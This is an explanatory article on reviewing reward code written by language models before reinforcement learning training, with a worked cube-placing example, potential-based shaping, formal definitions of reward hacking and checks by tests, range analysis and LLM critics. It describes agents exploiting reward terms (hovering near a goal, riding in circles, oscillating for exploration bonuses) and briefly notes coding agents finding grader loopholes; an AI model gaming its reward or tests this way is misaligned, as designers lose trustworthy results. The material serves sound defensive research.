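# Checking reward code written by language models before training: human review, tests and previews

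## What reward code is and when it can be checked

Reward code is a program that scores a learning agent's behaviour. It takes in facts about a task in progress, such as the position of a robot's gripper, the speed of a car or whether a door is open, and returns a number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, then adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise that number. Engineers have long written reward code by hand, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly had large language models write it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compiling a verbal description into an executable reward function. Reward code can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. Training takes time and money and may produce an agent that has learned something nobody wanted, so designers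 have good reason to look for faults in the code before training starts.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. At each step, an agent observes all or part of its environment's state and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule that chooses the actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A trajectory, also called a rollout or an episode, is the record of states and actions in one attempt at the task.

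The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical reason, that without it the sum of rewards over an endless task may grow without limit. A task with a fixed number of steps doesn't need the discount. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so behaviour matters only if it changes that return. The expected return is the average over everything random in the environment and in the policy's choices.

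The simplest reward code returns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This is called a sparse reward, and it is hard for agents to learn from. Every failed attempt gets the same total, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so the agent has nothing to guide its search until it happens to succeed. Even then, it has to work out which of its many actions led to success.

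Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving closer to an object or gripping it. This is called a shaped or dense reward. Good shaping is hard enough to write that ManiSkill, a robot simulator, makes the dense reward optional for new tasks. Shaping can also change which policy is best. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without ever trying to win. One family of shaping terms avoids this problem. Each state s has a fixed value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the additions change the total only by a constant. Much reward code does not take this form.

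### The reward design problem

What a designer wants from a trained policy is distinct from what the reward code rewards. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes this distinction. It calls the designer's standard "fitness", written F, and defines the best reward as the one whose agent achieves the most fitness, whatever form the reward takes.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how much a good reward function can differ from the designer's measure of fitness. A simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many produced fitter agents than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of these included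 a penalty for thirst, which was not part of the fitness measure. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and when rewards made quenching thirst too attractive, the agents neglected to eat.

In current notation the reward design problem is to find

R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

where R is a candidate reward, A is the training procedure that turns a reward into a policy, F scores the policy by the designer's standard, and E averages over the randomness of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for machine-written rewards, illustrates the symbols with a robot that must lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. R might add up separate payments for reaching, lifting and holding. F is the share of attempts in which the hold succeeds, so eight successes in ten give F = 0.8.

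F takes a policy as its input, so a reviewer cannot apply it to reward code, and before training there is no policy to apply it to. The value of F(A(R)) also depends on the training procedure, A. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Eureka* that the same reward can perform very differently under another algorithm, or under the same algorithm with other settings. A pre-training check is any test or review of reward code before the full training run that will use it. Such a check is therefore a forecast of F(A(R)) from R and whatever else the reviewer knows.

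A reviewer also can't judge reward code by how closely it resembles a known good reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between machine-written rewards and the rewards that ship with the benchmarks. In two groups of tasks, that distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies scored (−0.08 in one and +0.08 in the other).

When F appears in a paper as a number, it is usually a benchmark's measure of success, which may itself leave out part of what a person wants. Ma and colleagues make this point about the task scores they use.

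### How a language model writes reward code

People normally designed rewards by trial and error well before they used language models for it. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working that way, and 89% said their rewards were not the best possible. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built in 2023, automated this trial and error, and most later work followed its approach.

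A search with Eureka starts from a short description of the task, such as "to open the cabinet door", and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the lines that define the state and action variables, leaving out any existing reward. The prompt describes the language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) as a "reward engineer" and instructs it to write a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component. The system prompt in *MLREF* (2026) uses almost the same wording.

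GPT-4 then wrote 16 candidate programs independently of one another. Some crashed, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trained one policy under each working program, scored the policies by F, and kept the program that produced the highest-scoring one. It also compiled a text listing the value of every reward component, and of F, at intervals during training, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. The next prompt contained the winning program, the reflection and advice on how to use it. The advice was to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stayed near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changed during training, and to bring any component that was much larger than the others into a suitable range. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new programs from this prompt. Each search had five rounds and each task got five searches, so Eureka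 trained as many as 400 policies per task.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, as measured by the benchmarks. When the feedback gave only the overall score, without the breakdown by component, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Three years later the loop has the same shape with more variety inside it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, whose benchmark, BIRD, contains versions of 14 published methods, divides it into five stages:

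1. **Generation.** A model proposes candidate programs.
2. **Verification.** Some methods screen the candidates, to avoid paying for training under hopeless ones.
3. **Policy training.** Each surviving candidate trains one or more policies.
4. **Evaluation.** The method judges the policies, either by the benchmark's score or, in methods without access to it, by other means such as a vision-language model that rates images of the behaviour.
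5. **Selection.** One or several candidates go forward to seed the next round.

Eureka largely lacked a verification stage, since programs that crashed just dropped out. In BIRD's experiments, every candidate had to parse, define a function of the expected form, avoid forbidden symbols, and run for one step within 60 seconds, returning finite numbers of the right shape. In one round on a button-pressing task, all eight candidates met these modest requirements, but the policy trained under the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained under the worst never succeeded.

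Most searches in that comparison trained 40 policies, one for each of eight candidates in each of five rounds. On two simulated humanoid tasks, 93 searches took about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly 24 hours per search. Simulated robotics is a cheap setting for reinforcement learning, but a check that removed even half of the bad candidates before training would still save a significant amount of money.

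### Three points at which a check can happen

**Before any training**, the reviewer has the program, the task description and the environment. The reviewer may also have trajectories from earlier or hand-scripted policies, and can run the program on them, but cannot yet see any behaviour that this reward has produced. Checks at this stage take little time or compute, and people or machines can apply them to every candidate.

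**After a short trial run**, the policy's behavior shows what the reward encourages. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) checks reward programs both before and after such a run. Its method first runs each new program on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where faulty code can do no damage. If the program fails, the language model gets up to three more tries. A program that passes is then used in a short "probe" training run. If the resulting policy's success rate reaches a set threshold, full training begins. Otherwise, the model receives a diagnosis of the failure and revises the program, and the probe is repeated, up to a fixed number of rounds.

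How far to trust a short run depends on how much the agent can already do. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a partly trained agent, including its policy and full training state, once for each candidate reward. Each copy trained briefly under its own candidate, and the copies were then compared on a common measure. The copies started out identical, so luck in earlier training did not create differences between them. On a cabinet-opening task with three candidates, early rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward designed to get learning started. Later, a different candidate won consistently. A weak policy has not yet reached the situations in which the candidates differ, so an early trial can pick the wrong winner and presumably also miss a fault.

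**After a full training cycle but before the next one**, A(R) exists, so people can watch it and, where F is a number, measure it. This is the strongest evidence about a reward, but it also takes the most resources to get, since it requires the training that a check was supposed to save. It also applies only to the old program. Once a model has revised the code in response to what people saw, the new version has no training history, and a reviewer who wants to judge it before training is back at the first point.

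Much of what the literature calls human feedback on reward code comes after a training run. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an interactive version of its method in which users comment after every training cycle, based on videos and a learning curve, without seeing the code. Eureka's variant with human feedback likewise replaces the automatic reflection on a finished training run with a person's remarks. REvolve, a later method included in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, has people choose between videos of trained policies. These experiments can show that people are able to correct behaviour they have watched, but they did not test whether the same people could have predicted it from the code.

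### An example program

A small invented case makes the checks easier to compare. A robot arm must place a cube on a marker, and it has at most 200 steps to do so. A language model has returned this reward code:

```python
import math

def reward(d, on_marker):
    # d: distance from the cube to the marker, in metres
    # on_marker: True once the cube is in place on the marker
    closeness = 0.5 * (1 - math.tanh(5 * d))
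    success = 10.0 if on_marker else 0.0
    done = on_marker            # success ends the attempt
    return closeness + success, done
```

The environment calls the function once per step and stops the attempt after step 200 if the cube is still not in place. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum.

The program has two reward terms. The success term gives 10 once, and the attempt ends there. The closeness term gives 0.5 × (1 − tanh(distance / 0.2)) at every step, with distance in metres. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the reward is largest when the cube is at the marker: 0.5 there, 0.27 at 10 centimetres, about 0.12 at 20 centimetres, and just under 0.01 at half a metre. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, part of its teaching material for robot simulation, contains a function with the same form, 1 − tanh(distance / std). Neither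 reward term depends on how hard the robot presses.

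## What makes a reward term exploitable

The cube-placing program has two serious faults, although it runs without errors and gives its largest single reward for the outcome the designer wants. A robot can earn a higher return by holding the cube beside the marker than by putting it down, and a crushed cube earns the same 10 points as an intact one.

A reward term is exploitable if a policy can use it to gain return while doing worse by the designer's standard, F. To show this, a reviewer needs two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher return, B has the higher F, and A's lead in return disappears when the term is deleted. F covers everything the designer values, so doing worse on one part of it doesn't always mean a lower F. A car that accelerates gently to save fuel loses some time, for example, but the designer may want that trade. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox,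 Allievi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such trades between things the designer values from gains on a term that is only a hint about how to behave, which can come at the expense of the overall result.

### Other faults that ruin training

The simplest fault is a crash. If the cube program read a variable that the simulator does not supply, it would stop at the first step and no agent would learn from it.

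A coding slip is a line that runs but does not compute what its author meant. Writing 1 + tanh in place of 1 − tanh would reward the arm for moving the cube away. A wrong unit would be harder to notice. With the distance in centimetres, the closeness term at 2 cm would be 0.5 × (1 − tanh 10), which is practically zero, so the arm would get no guidance until the cube was within a few millimetres of the marker. If the line measured the distance to the marker from the gripper instead of the cube, the arm could earn the reward by moving an empty gripper there. A slip like this last one makes the term exploitable, but the fix is obvious once someone notices the slip. The actual closeness term computes exactly what its author intended.

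A reward can also be correct but hard to learn from. Without the closeness term, the program would rank policies by how often they succeed, as the designer wants, but its reward would be sparse. In a training log, an agent that fails to learn has low return and low success, whereas one that exploits a term tends to have high return and low success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses this difference as a rule of thumb for diagnosing model-written rewards. The two recurring failures in its audit were misreadings of the environment's interface and "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. Rewards too weak to guide learning were rarer.

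### The first fault: hovering

Suppose the robot has brought the cube to within 2 cm of the marker by step 50. The closeness term there is 0.5 × (1 − tanh 0.1), or about 0.45 per step. If the robot holds the cube still for the remaining 150 steps, it earns about 67.5 over those steps. If it places the cube on the next step, it earns 10.5 (10 for success and a last closeness reward of 0.5), and the attempt ends. Hovering therefore earns more, although the designer would count it as a failure. Placing the cube at once earns more than hovering to the end only if 23 or fewer steps remain.

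Raising the success reward to 100 would make finishing better than never finishing, but the agent would still gain by delaying, because each extra step adds 0.45 and the success reward can still be collected at the end. An agent that could see the step count would earn the most by waiting until step 200 to place the cube, which would leave no time for a second try if the first attempt failed.

The discount factor also affects whether the robot gains by hovering. With γ = 0.99, the 150 hovering steps are worth about 35, still far more than the 10.5 for finishing immediately. With γ = 0.95, they are worth only about 9, so the robot does better to finish. Whether this particular exploit works therefore depends on the training configuration as well as the reward code, and a reviewer who has only the code cannot work it out.

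The terms are exploitable together because the closeness reward repeats, while the success reward comes once and ends all further reward. Each term looks sensible alone, and rewarding closeness is a standard way to help an agent find a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a small environment with the same structure. An agent passes through a waypoint, with a penalty of 1, to reach a goal worth a large amount M, and then faces a long wait before it can try again. If the reward code mistakenly gives even M/20 at the waypoint, and the wait is long enough, the policy with the highest return stays at the waypoint forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The paper traces this result to two properties that the cube task shares: the agent can't return to the goal often, and it can easily remain in a state that is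 valuable only as a step towards the goal.

The sizes of the terms matter as much as their form. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object to a target. The robot gets a bonus b whenever it touches the object, minus the object's distance from the target. With a well-chosen b, the reward guides the robot to the object and then to the target. If b is too large, keeping contact can matter more than moving the object.

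People also write rewards of this kind. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that at least 13 rewarded or penalised behaviour that was only a means to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none explicitly separated this shaping from the true objective.

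### Potential-based shaping

To prevent hovering, a designer can reward changes in closeness instead of closeness itself, using shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding such terms does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

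An agent can exploit a reward term that lacks this form. In a 1998 bicycle simulation, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short path in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and each step forward also earns 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a net gain of 1, which the agent can keep repeating. If the reward came from a potential, the step back would lose the 3 that the step forward earned, and the round trip would give a net loss of 2.

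The general argument is a short piece of algebra, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for attempts that end. Over an attempt that runs from state s₀ to state s_N, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The shaping terms therefore add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy influences the final state s_N but not the starting state s₀, so only Φ(s_N) can favour one policy over another. Grześ concludes that the potential must count as zero at whatever state an attempt stops in, even if it stops because time has run out. His counterexample has two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so an agent that maximises shaped reward should choose the ending with no reward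 whenever γ is above about 0.1.

In the cube example, with Φ equal to the old closeness term and no discounting, Φ(s₀) is about 0.007 if the cube starts half a metre away. Bringing it to 2 cm earns 0.443 in total, by any route and at any speed, and each further step of hovering earns nothing. When time runs out, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 0.45, so the hovering robot ends with −0.007. A robot that places the cube ends with 9.993, which is exactly 10 more, the same difference as with the success reward alone.

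Failing to set the final potential to zero would do less harm here than in Grześ's example, because the potential never exceeds 0.5, but it would still do some. Ignoring the constant Φ(s₀), a clumsy robot that succeeds in 4% of its attempts and otherwise knocks the cube back to half a metre away would average about 0.43 per attempt. A robot that hovers and never succeeds would get 0.45, so the program would rank it higher.

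To use this form, the function needs the distance before and after each step and a signal that the attempt has ended. The example function receives only the current distance. The environment enforces the 200-step limit but doesn't pass the function a signal when the limit is reached.

Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies the same even if the potential function Φ is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes, although a bad Φ presumably gives poor guidance. For tasks that never end, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that the whole ranking stays the same, not just the top, provided that the behaviours being compared share the same distribution of starting states.

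The condition on final states has a drawback, however. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only the goal carries a reward, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return, as if there were no shaping. The paper's method leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

Most reward code written by language models lacks this guarantee, because the theorem only covers a term added to an existing task reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) observes that a generated program often replaces the task reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply unless someone explicitly links the two. The programs in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* do add to a task reward, but they aren't required to take the potential-based form. That paper considers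 one-off bonuses for milestones safer than bonuses at every step, since an agent can't accumulate them, but notes that even one-off bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Its results suggest that the risk is real. On a small navigation task with lava to avoid, agents with only the sparse task reward succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for agents with shaping code from a single model call. Both figures varied widely between runs, and a low success rate alone does not show that the agents exploited the reward.

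### The second fault: a crushed cube

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even if that ranking is wrong. The success term gives 10 for a cube on the marker, whatever state the cube is in, and shaping would not correct this.

Suppose a robot with a gentle grip drops the cube in one attempt out of ten, while a robot with a hard grip never drops it but always crushes it. The success term gives the gentle robot 9 points on average and the hard-gripping robot 10. If the designer wants intact cubes, F is 0.9 for the gentle robot and 0 for the hard-gripping one. If the two grips were equally reliable, the success term would give both the same average, and which one the agent learned might depend on chance.

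The fault in this program is a missing requirement, not an incorrect line. The success term technically meets the definition of an exploitable term because it rewards the damage, but deleting or rescaling it would not help. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work by Amodei and others, describe leaving something out of a reward as implicitly stating indifference to it. In their example, a car is rewarded for progress towards a destination regardless of its passengers' experience, so it may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

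Fixing the cube program requires adding contact force, or the cube's condition, to the function's inputs. A reviewer can see from the first line that the function receives neither, but cannot tell from the code whether that matters. It depends on how fragile the cube is, how strong the arm is, and whether breaking the cube is acceptable.

### Why review cannot certify reward code

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea of opposed rankings precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward code, and J₂(π) its expected return under the designer's standard, expressed as a second reward function. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

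J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Placing the cube and hovering beside the marker are such a pair.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward code counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers, so it is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so it is hackable.

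The safe version is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The code that counts the attic and the bedroom scores the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, even though the owner would score the second higher, at 1.5 to 0.6.

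Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is true of any two reward functions unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A stochastic policy chooses actions with some probability in each state, and its expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Adjusting the probabilities can shift those frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. Unless the two sets of weights agree on every such shift, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small shifts are still possible.

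Useful unhackable rewards do exist when the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not cover a robot arm that moves continuously, though a richer environment seems unlikely to be safer.

Correct potential-based shaping passes this test with respect to the reward it is added to, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Nearly all other reward code fails. A reviewer can therefore look for serious faults, and can prove one with a single pair of policies like placing and hovering. But finding none does not show that the code has no faults, because the theorem implies that some reversal almost always exists.

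The definition is arguably too strict to be a practical test, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts many harmless reversals, including tiny differences and behaviour that training would never discover. They suggest ignoring reversals whose harm falls below some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a reward is hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or harmful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the optimal one under the current reward and a reference policy, and can prove that no reversal occurs for that pair. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, but the designer doesn't have the optimal policy before training.

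### What each fault depends on

Whether an agent finds a reversal depends partly on how capable it is. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose with the imperfect one for a while, then suddenly collapsed. A reward that worked with a weak learner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

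Pan and colleagues also sorted imperfect rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, a scheme that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises. Those categories describe what is wrong with the reward. To choose a check, a designer also needs to know whether the evidence of a fault lies in the text of the code, the way the environment behaves or what the learner can do.

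| Fault | Cube example | Depends on the text? | Depends on the environment's dynamics? | Depends on the learner's ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The code reads a variable the simulator lacks | Yes, together with the simulator's interface | No | No |
| Coding slip | Distance in centimetres, not metres | Yes, but the reviewer must know the intended units and variables | Rarely | No, though the damage may vary |
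| Hard to learn from | 10 for success and nothing else | Partly: the lack of guidance is visible | Yes: how often random movement succeeds | Yes |
| Exploitable term | Hovering at 2 cm earns more than finishing | Partly: the sum also needs the time limit and discount factor | Yes: whether the arm can hold the cube there, and what ends an attempt | The fault does not, but its discovery does |
| Missing requirement | A crushed cube earns full reward | Only as an absence | Yes: whether the arm can crush the cube, and whether a hard grip helps | The fault does not, but its discovery does |

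## Running, unit testing and inspecting the code

Designers can check reward code without a trained policy by running it, writing tests for it, analysing its text or asking a language model to criticise it. Running the cube program and applying simple tests reveal nothing wrong, but a short calculation from its code exposes the hovering fault. The crushed cube is harder to catch, because a reviewer would have to think to ask about it.

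### Running the program

Xie and colleagues ran each program that GPT-4 wrote and sent any error message back to the model, repeating this until the program ran. This cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. To find out what the errors were, they also read 200 programs written without this feedback, half of them from prompts that included a worked example. The share that ran correctly was 87% without an example and 90% with one. Most of the failures came from errors about the simulator, such as using an attribute that belonged to a different object or did not exist. In each group, 3% of programs had mistakes in syntax or array shapes.

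Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, built a similar loop around GPT-3.5. It runs each new function on placeholder inputs and, if there is an error, prompts the model to fix the function using the last part of the error trace. Correction was not enough when the model was weak. When they used StarCoder, an open model of the time, to write functions that set goal positions for 32 tasks, only four ran even after correction, and only one gave valid positions.

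With 2026 models, this check rejects much less. Claude Opus 5 wrote the button-pressing rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, and all of them passed verification, including the useless one. The paper describes checks for coding errors as particularly useful with weaker models. None of the 30 design choices it tested was a verification check, so it does not show how much these checks help with a strong model. They are still worth running because they take seconds, while Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train a policy.

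A single run executes only the lines that its inputs reach. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), whose *Auto MC-Reward* system writes rewards for agents in the game Minecraft, note that some errors appear only once the agent is acting, such as reading a dictionary entry that does not exist yet. The placeholder inputs should therefore reach every branch. The cube program needs one call with the cube on the marker and one with it elsewhere.

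Some wrong names don't cause a crash. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty for approaching "magma", when the game's name for the block is "lava". The function receives a dictionary of only the blocks in view, so a search for "magma" finds nothing, as it would for a real block that was out of view. The program runs without an error, but the penalty never applies.

### Unit tests

A unit test calls a function on chosen inputs and checks what it returns. Once a reward function ran, Perez and colleagues gave its code back to the language model and prompted it to write such tests. They asked only for checks on whether the reward was positive (≥ 0) or negative (≤ 0) in particular states, and whether the success flag was 1 or 0. Checking the sign is sensible because a designer often knows which states are good without knowing what reward to give them.

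The example test that they publish doesn't follow these instructions. The task is to move a cube to a corner of a table, and the test asserts exact rewards, some to four decimal places. The expected reward is 0 for cubes that a comment describes as at the target, and 0.15 for cubes described as close to it. A function that passed would therefore give a higher reward for getting close to the target than for reaching it. The prompt also gives the table a height of 0.78 metres, with the robot's base on top, but the test puts the cubes at heights of 0.15 and 0.25 metres, well below the tabletop.

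Perez and colleagues used tests like these to compare generated goal positions with nine task descriptions, and found that the positions for at least three tasks did not match the descriptions. One of those tasks was to move a cube to 20 centimetres above the centre of the table. Perez and colleagues do not report how many faulty reward functions the tests stopped.

Three tests of the same kind for the cube program might be:

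```python
def test_placed():              # cube on the marker
    r, done = reward(0.0, True)
    assert r >= 0 and done      # r = 10.5

def test_near():                # cube 2 cm away
    r, done = reward(0.02, False)
    assert r >= 0 and not done  # r = 0.45

def test_far():                 # cube half a metre away
    r, done = reward(0.5, False)
    assert r >= 0 and not done  # r = 0.007
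```

All three tests pass. The sign checks could not have failed, because neither reward term can be negative. A stricter test would require the placed cube to earn more than the near cube, and the near cube more than the far one. The program passes that too, since 10.5 > 0.45 > 0.007. But hovering for 150 steps earns 67.5, while finishing earns 10.5. Each test checks a single call, but the fault appears only when rewards are summed over many calls, so only a test that compares whole trajectories would catch it.

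The stricter test, which checks the order of the rewards, is still useful. If the model had written 1 + tanh instead of 1 − tanh, the near cube would get a reward of 0.55 and the far one 0.99. Both are positive, so the three tests above would pass, but the stricter test would fail.

Unit tests also miss errors in what the simulator sends to the function. If the simulator measures distance in centimetres, the tests still pass, because their author entered distances in metres. A test for the crushed cube can't be written, because the call would be `reward(0.0, True)`, the same as for an intact cube.

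### Inspecting the code without running it

Static inspection means analysing a program's text without executing it. Programmers routinely do this with tools called linters. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a linter called Pylint, which sorts its findings into fatal problems, errors, warnings, breaches of convention and suggestions for restructuring. In reward code, a warning about an unused variable can reveal a missing term. If a function takes contact force as an input but never uses it, the model may have included the input for a squeezing penalty and then left the penalty out. The cube program uses both of its inputs, so Pylint would probably report missing documentation but nothing that affects the robot.

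More useful checks require some knowledge of rewards. A reviewer can compare the unit the comment gives for the distance, metres, with the unit the simulator supplies. A reviewer can also check whether each term rises or falls as it should. The closeness term, 0.5 × (1 − tanh(5d)), falls as the distance d rises, for every value of d, as the designer wants. If the code had 1 + tanh(5d) instead, the term would rise with d, and the check would catch the mistake without any test cases.

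The check that finds the hovering fault works out the range of each term:

- d is at least 0, so tanh(5d) lies between 0 and 1.
- 1 − tanh(5d) therefore also lies between 0 and 1, and the closeness term between 0 and 0.5.
- The success term is 0 or 10, and the attempt ends when it is 10.

Only the closeness term repeats, so over 150 remaining steps it could add up to as much as 0.5 × 150 = 75, far more than the 10.5 for finishing. This calculation needs no simulator or policy. A program could check every candidate the same way by multiplying the most that the repeating terms can give per step by the number of remaining steps and comparing the result with the reward for finishing. With these numbers, it would flag any attempt with more than 21 steps left.

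Applying the rule requires the time limit and the discount factor as well as the code. With discounting, a reward of 0.5 per step is worth at most 0.5 / (1 − γ) in total, however long the episode lasts. For γ = 0.95 the maximum is 10, so hovering is never the better strategy, whatever the time limit. For γ = 0.99 it is 50, so the warning still applies.

Capping the reward for each step does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues kept only the sign of the model's numbers, so that the intermediate reward was always 0.1, 0 or −0.1 and the reward for the final outcome was 1, 0 or −1. This kept rewards in a reasonable range and meant the model did not have to tune numbers. But their agents had up to 60,000 steps to find a diamond. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the intermediate rewards could add up to almost 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, compared with 1 for the diamond. In one search, the agent learned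 to move back and forth to collect a reward meant for exploration. The system detected this only after training, though calculating the sum beforehand would have shown the risk.

These bounds can also raise false alarms, because a robot may not be able to get all the reward a term allows. For example, if the cube slid away whenever the arm held it near the marker, hovering would be impossible and the warning would be wrong.

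Whether a reward has a flaw can depend on the environment, as with a cube-stacking reward that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues. The robot had to put one cube on top of another and let go. While it held the cube, it could earn up to 1 per step for each of three things: keeping the gripper near the cube, gripping it, and having it near its destination. Success earned 5 in place of all three. If the attempt continues after success, finishing earns 5 per step and holding on earns at most 3, so this comparison reveals no flaw. If success ends the attempt, finishing earns 5 only once, and the robot can earn up to 6 by holding on for two more steps.

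The trained robot did stack the cube and keep hold of it, but the code alone is not enough to determine why. Even if the attempt continued after success, letting go would cut the reward from 3 to at most 1 unless the cube was already still and in place. That drop might have been enough to discourage the robot from trying to let go.

Comparing ranges can also show that a term is too small to matter. In *CRAFT* (2025), a system that trains several robots to work together, robots learning to lift a pot never raised it the required five centimetres. After that training run, a vision-language model analysed the learning curves and attributed the failure to a lifting reward that was too weak relative to the reward for keeping the pot balanced. The robots completed the task with a revised reward. Comparing the two ranges might have shown the imbalance earlier, although a term with a wide range can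 still have little influence if its value hardly changes with the robot's behaviour.

Few static or formal checkers for reward code have been published. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) presents a related checker for the surrounding training program. The paper identifies 11 types of fault from 761 forum posts and issue reports, such as leaving out exploration or failing to detect the end of an attempt. None of them concerns how the reward is defined. Three of the 19 practitioners who reviewed the list brought up problem definition, including reward functions, but the paper treats this as not directly related to program faults.

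*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses reward terms directly, measuring how similar they are in wording and meaning and marking ambiguous or redundant ones for revision. This could simplify a cluttered program, but the closeness term is neither ambiguous nor redundant.

The range check requires no specialised tool, but it covers only the kind of exploit that its author anticipated. Graders for coding agents have the same limit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that closing known loopholes before training is not enough, because agents may find others as they improve.

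### A language model as critic

A language model can look for faults that no one has turned into a rule. The Reward Critic in Auto MC-Reward is an early example. GPT-4 plays every part in the system, and the review works as follows:

1. The Reward Designer writes the program, with its reasoning in comments at the top.
2. The Reward Critic receives the program together with the task description, facts about the game, an explanation of the inputs and the required format.
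3. It checks whether the code matches the comments, meets the format and other requirements, and fits the facts about the game.
4. It returns its reasoning, a pass or fail, and a critique.
5. If the program fails, the Designer revises it and submits it again, for up to three reviews.
6. Training begins. According to the published pseudocode, this happens even if the program fails its third review, in which case the Designer's last revision goes into training without one.

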